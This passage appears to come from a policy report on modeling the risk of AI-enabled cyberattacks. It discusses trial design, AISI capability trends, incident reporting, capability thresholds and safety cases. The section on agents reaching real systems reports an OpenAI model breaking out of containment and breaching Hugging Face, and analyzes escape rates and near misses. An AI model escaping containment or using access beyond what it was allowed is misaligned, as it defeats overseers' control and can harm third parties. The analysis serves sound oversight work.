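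Such trials need many participants. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 percent of novices complete a difficult laboratory task without AI and 15 percent complete it with AI. In a trial with 75 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +16 percentage points. A real 50 percent relative increase in the success rate would be hard to distinguish from no effect or from a much larger one. For some attackers, no realistic trial is possible. Murray and colleagues point out that researchers cannot run one with the most capable state hackers attacking espionage targets.

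### How quickly the numbers expire

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since done significantly better than that trend.

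If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every 8 months, it grows 2.8-fold in one year and eightfold in two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold in one year and about 35-fold in two. AISI warns that its curve is neither a forecast nor a law, and a longer task does not mean proportionally more harm. But if an agency needed two years to turn an analysis into a rule and treated today's capabilities as fixed, the models it analyzed would have been replaced by the time the rule took effect.

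Murray and colleagues partly solve this problem by linking risk to test scores. When a better model appears, an analyst can use its score to get a new estimate without consulting the experts again. This stops working once AI models can solve the hardest tasks in the benchmark, because every later model gets the same top score. The method also updates only the attackers' side of the estimate. If companies improve their defenses, or free models catch up with restricted ones, the experts have to redo their estimates.

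### Agents that reached real systems

Axios reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such an event could serve as a precursor, like the near misses that NRC staff run through their risk models.

An AI agent's documented escape from its test environment is good evidence that containment can fail, but not of how close the agent came to causing a catastrophe. Judging that would require estimating whether the agent could have reached something more dangerous, whether anyone would have stopped it, and how much harm it could have done. No established event tree contains those steps.

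Analysts also need to know how often containment holds. Suppose developers reported five escapes in a year. The escape rate would be 1 in 2,000 if they had run agents with similar abilities and access 10,000 times, but 1 in 2 million if they had run them 10 million times. At a million runs a year, the expected number of escapes would be 500 a year at the first rate and one every two years at the second. A regulator would therefore need to know the number of runs and the access each agent had, as well as the number of escapes.

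Jackson and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. These reports give the number of serious failures but not the number of runs. A regulator would also have to decide whether an attempted escape counts if the last barrier stops it. Such near misses are the most useful events for a precursor program because they are more common than successful escapes, but they are also the easiest to leave unreported. If a new rule widens what developers must report, recorded incidents may rise even as systems become safer.

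Workshop participants wanted a trusted third party to collect such reports, as NASA does for aviation, where airlines had hesitated to give safety data directly to their regulator. Participants also favored legal protection for developers who report in good faith. Even with both measures, a regulator would not know how many runs took place unless developers had to report that too.

Data on misuse have the same gap. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes the question of how many large financial companies suffer data breaches each year, out of all those that attackers target with AI. That is the right form for a risk model because it includes both failures and exposure. But no public source has complete data for either number. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which the framework cites, recorded 3,809 incidents and 1,300 confirmed breaches, only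 50 of them at large organizations. The ratio of breaches to incidents, 34 percent, does not measure an attacker's chance of success, because many failed attacks are never recorded.

The framework counts an attack as AI-enabled if the attacker used AI for any purpose. Nearly every attack may soon meet that definition, including many in which AI made no difference. The count would then be little help in estimating how many attacks a rule on AI could prevent.

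### Thresholds and safety cases

Most frontier developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, instead of estimating risk in this way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that Meta, for example, has referred to software flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find, and that the AI company Magic has referred to a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes an early warning when a model's safety score on Cybench falls below 0.6.

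The main advantage of a threshold is that a developer can test for it now, without knowing how many people will attempt attacks or how much damage they will do. The NRC's traditional deterministic approach similarly sets challenges that a plant must withstand. A threshold can also trigger action while experts' estimates of the risk still differ by a factor of ten.

Murray and colleagues object that developers who never measure risk cannot tell how much their safeguards reduce it, or whether the reduction is enough. Anterola and colleagues add that companies' thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI defines its "High" threshold for cyberattacks by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the added harm, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks. When competitors' promises differ this much,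 companies may be tempted to match the weakest.

Those are good reasons for common thresholds, but they do not show that a risk estimate would be better. A company could choose favorable inputs for a risk model as easily as it could choose a lenient threshold, and an outsider might find the inputs harder to check. Many workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building while the data remain so poor, because the detail can give a false impression of accuracy. Explicit inputs give critics something specific to challenge, but only if developers publish them, and some of the details could help attackers. Participants therefore suggested sharing general findings widely and sensitive ones only with trusted technical bodies.

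A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can work without frequencies. For example, if tests show convincingly that a model cannot help with a dangerous task, the developer does not need to know how many people would ask it to. Once the model can help, that argument fails, and the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases rather than an alternative to them, since a safety case need not cover every danger or estimate how likely each one is.

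The choice also depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release may want a cautious upper estimate of the risk, while one choosing between two safeguards may only need to know which reduces the risk more. Thresholds could help with the second decision if developers tested safeguards as well as the model's abilities. When a model crosses a threshold and its developer adds safeguards, the developer could measure how often skilled testers get dangerous help before and after, and publish both figures. These would be first estimates of a₀ and a₁, which are missing from the SaferAI models.
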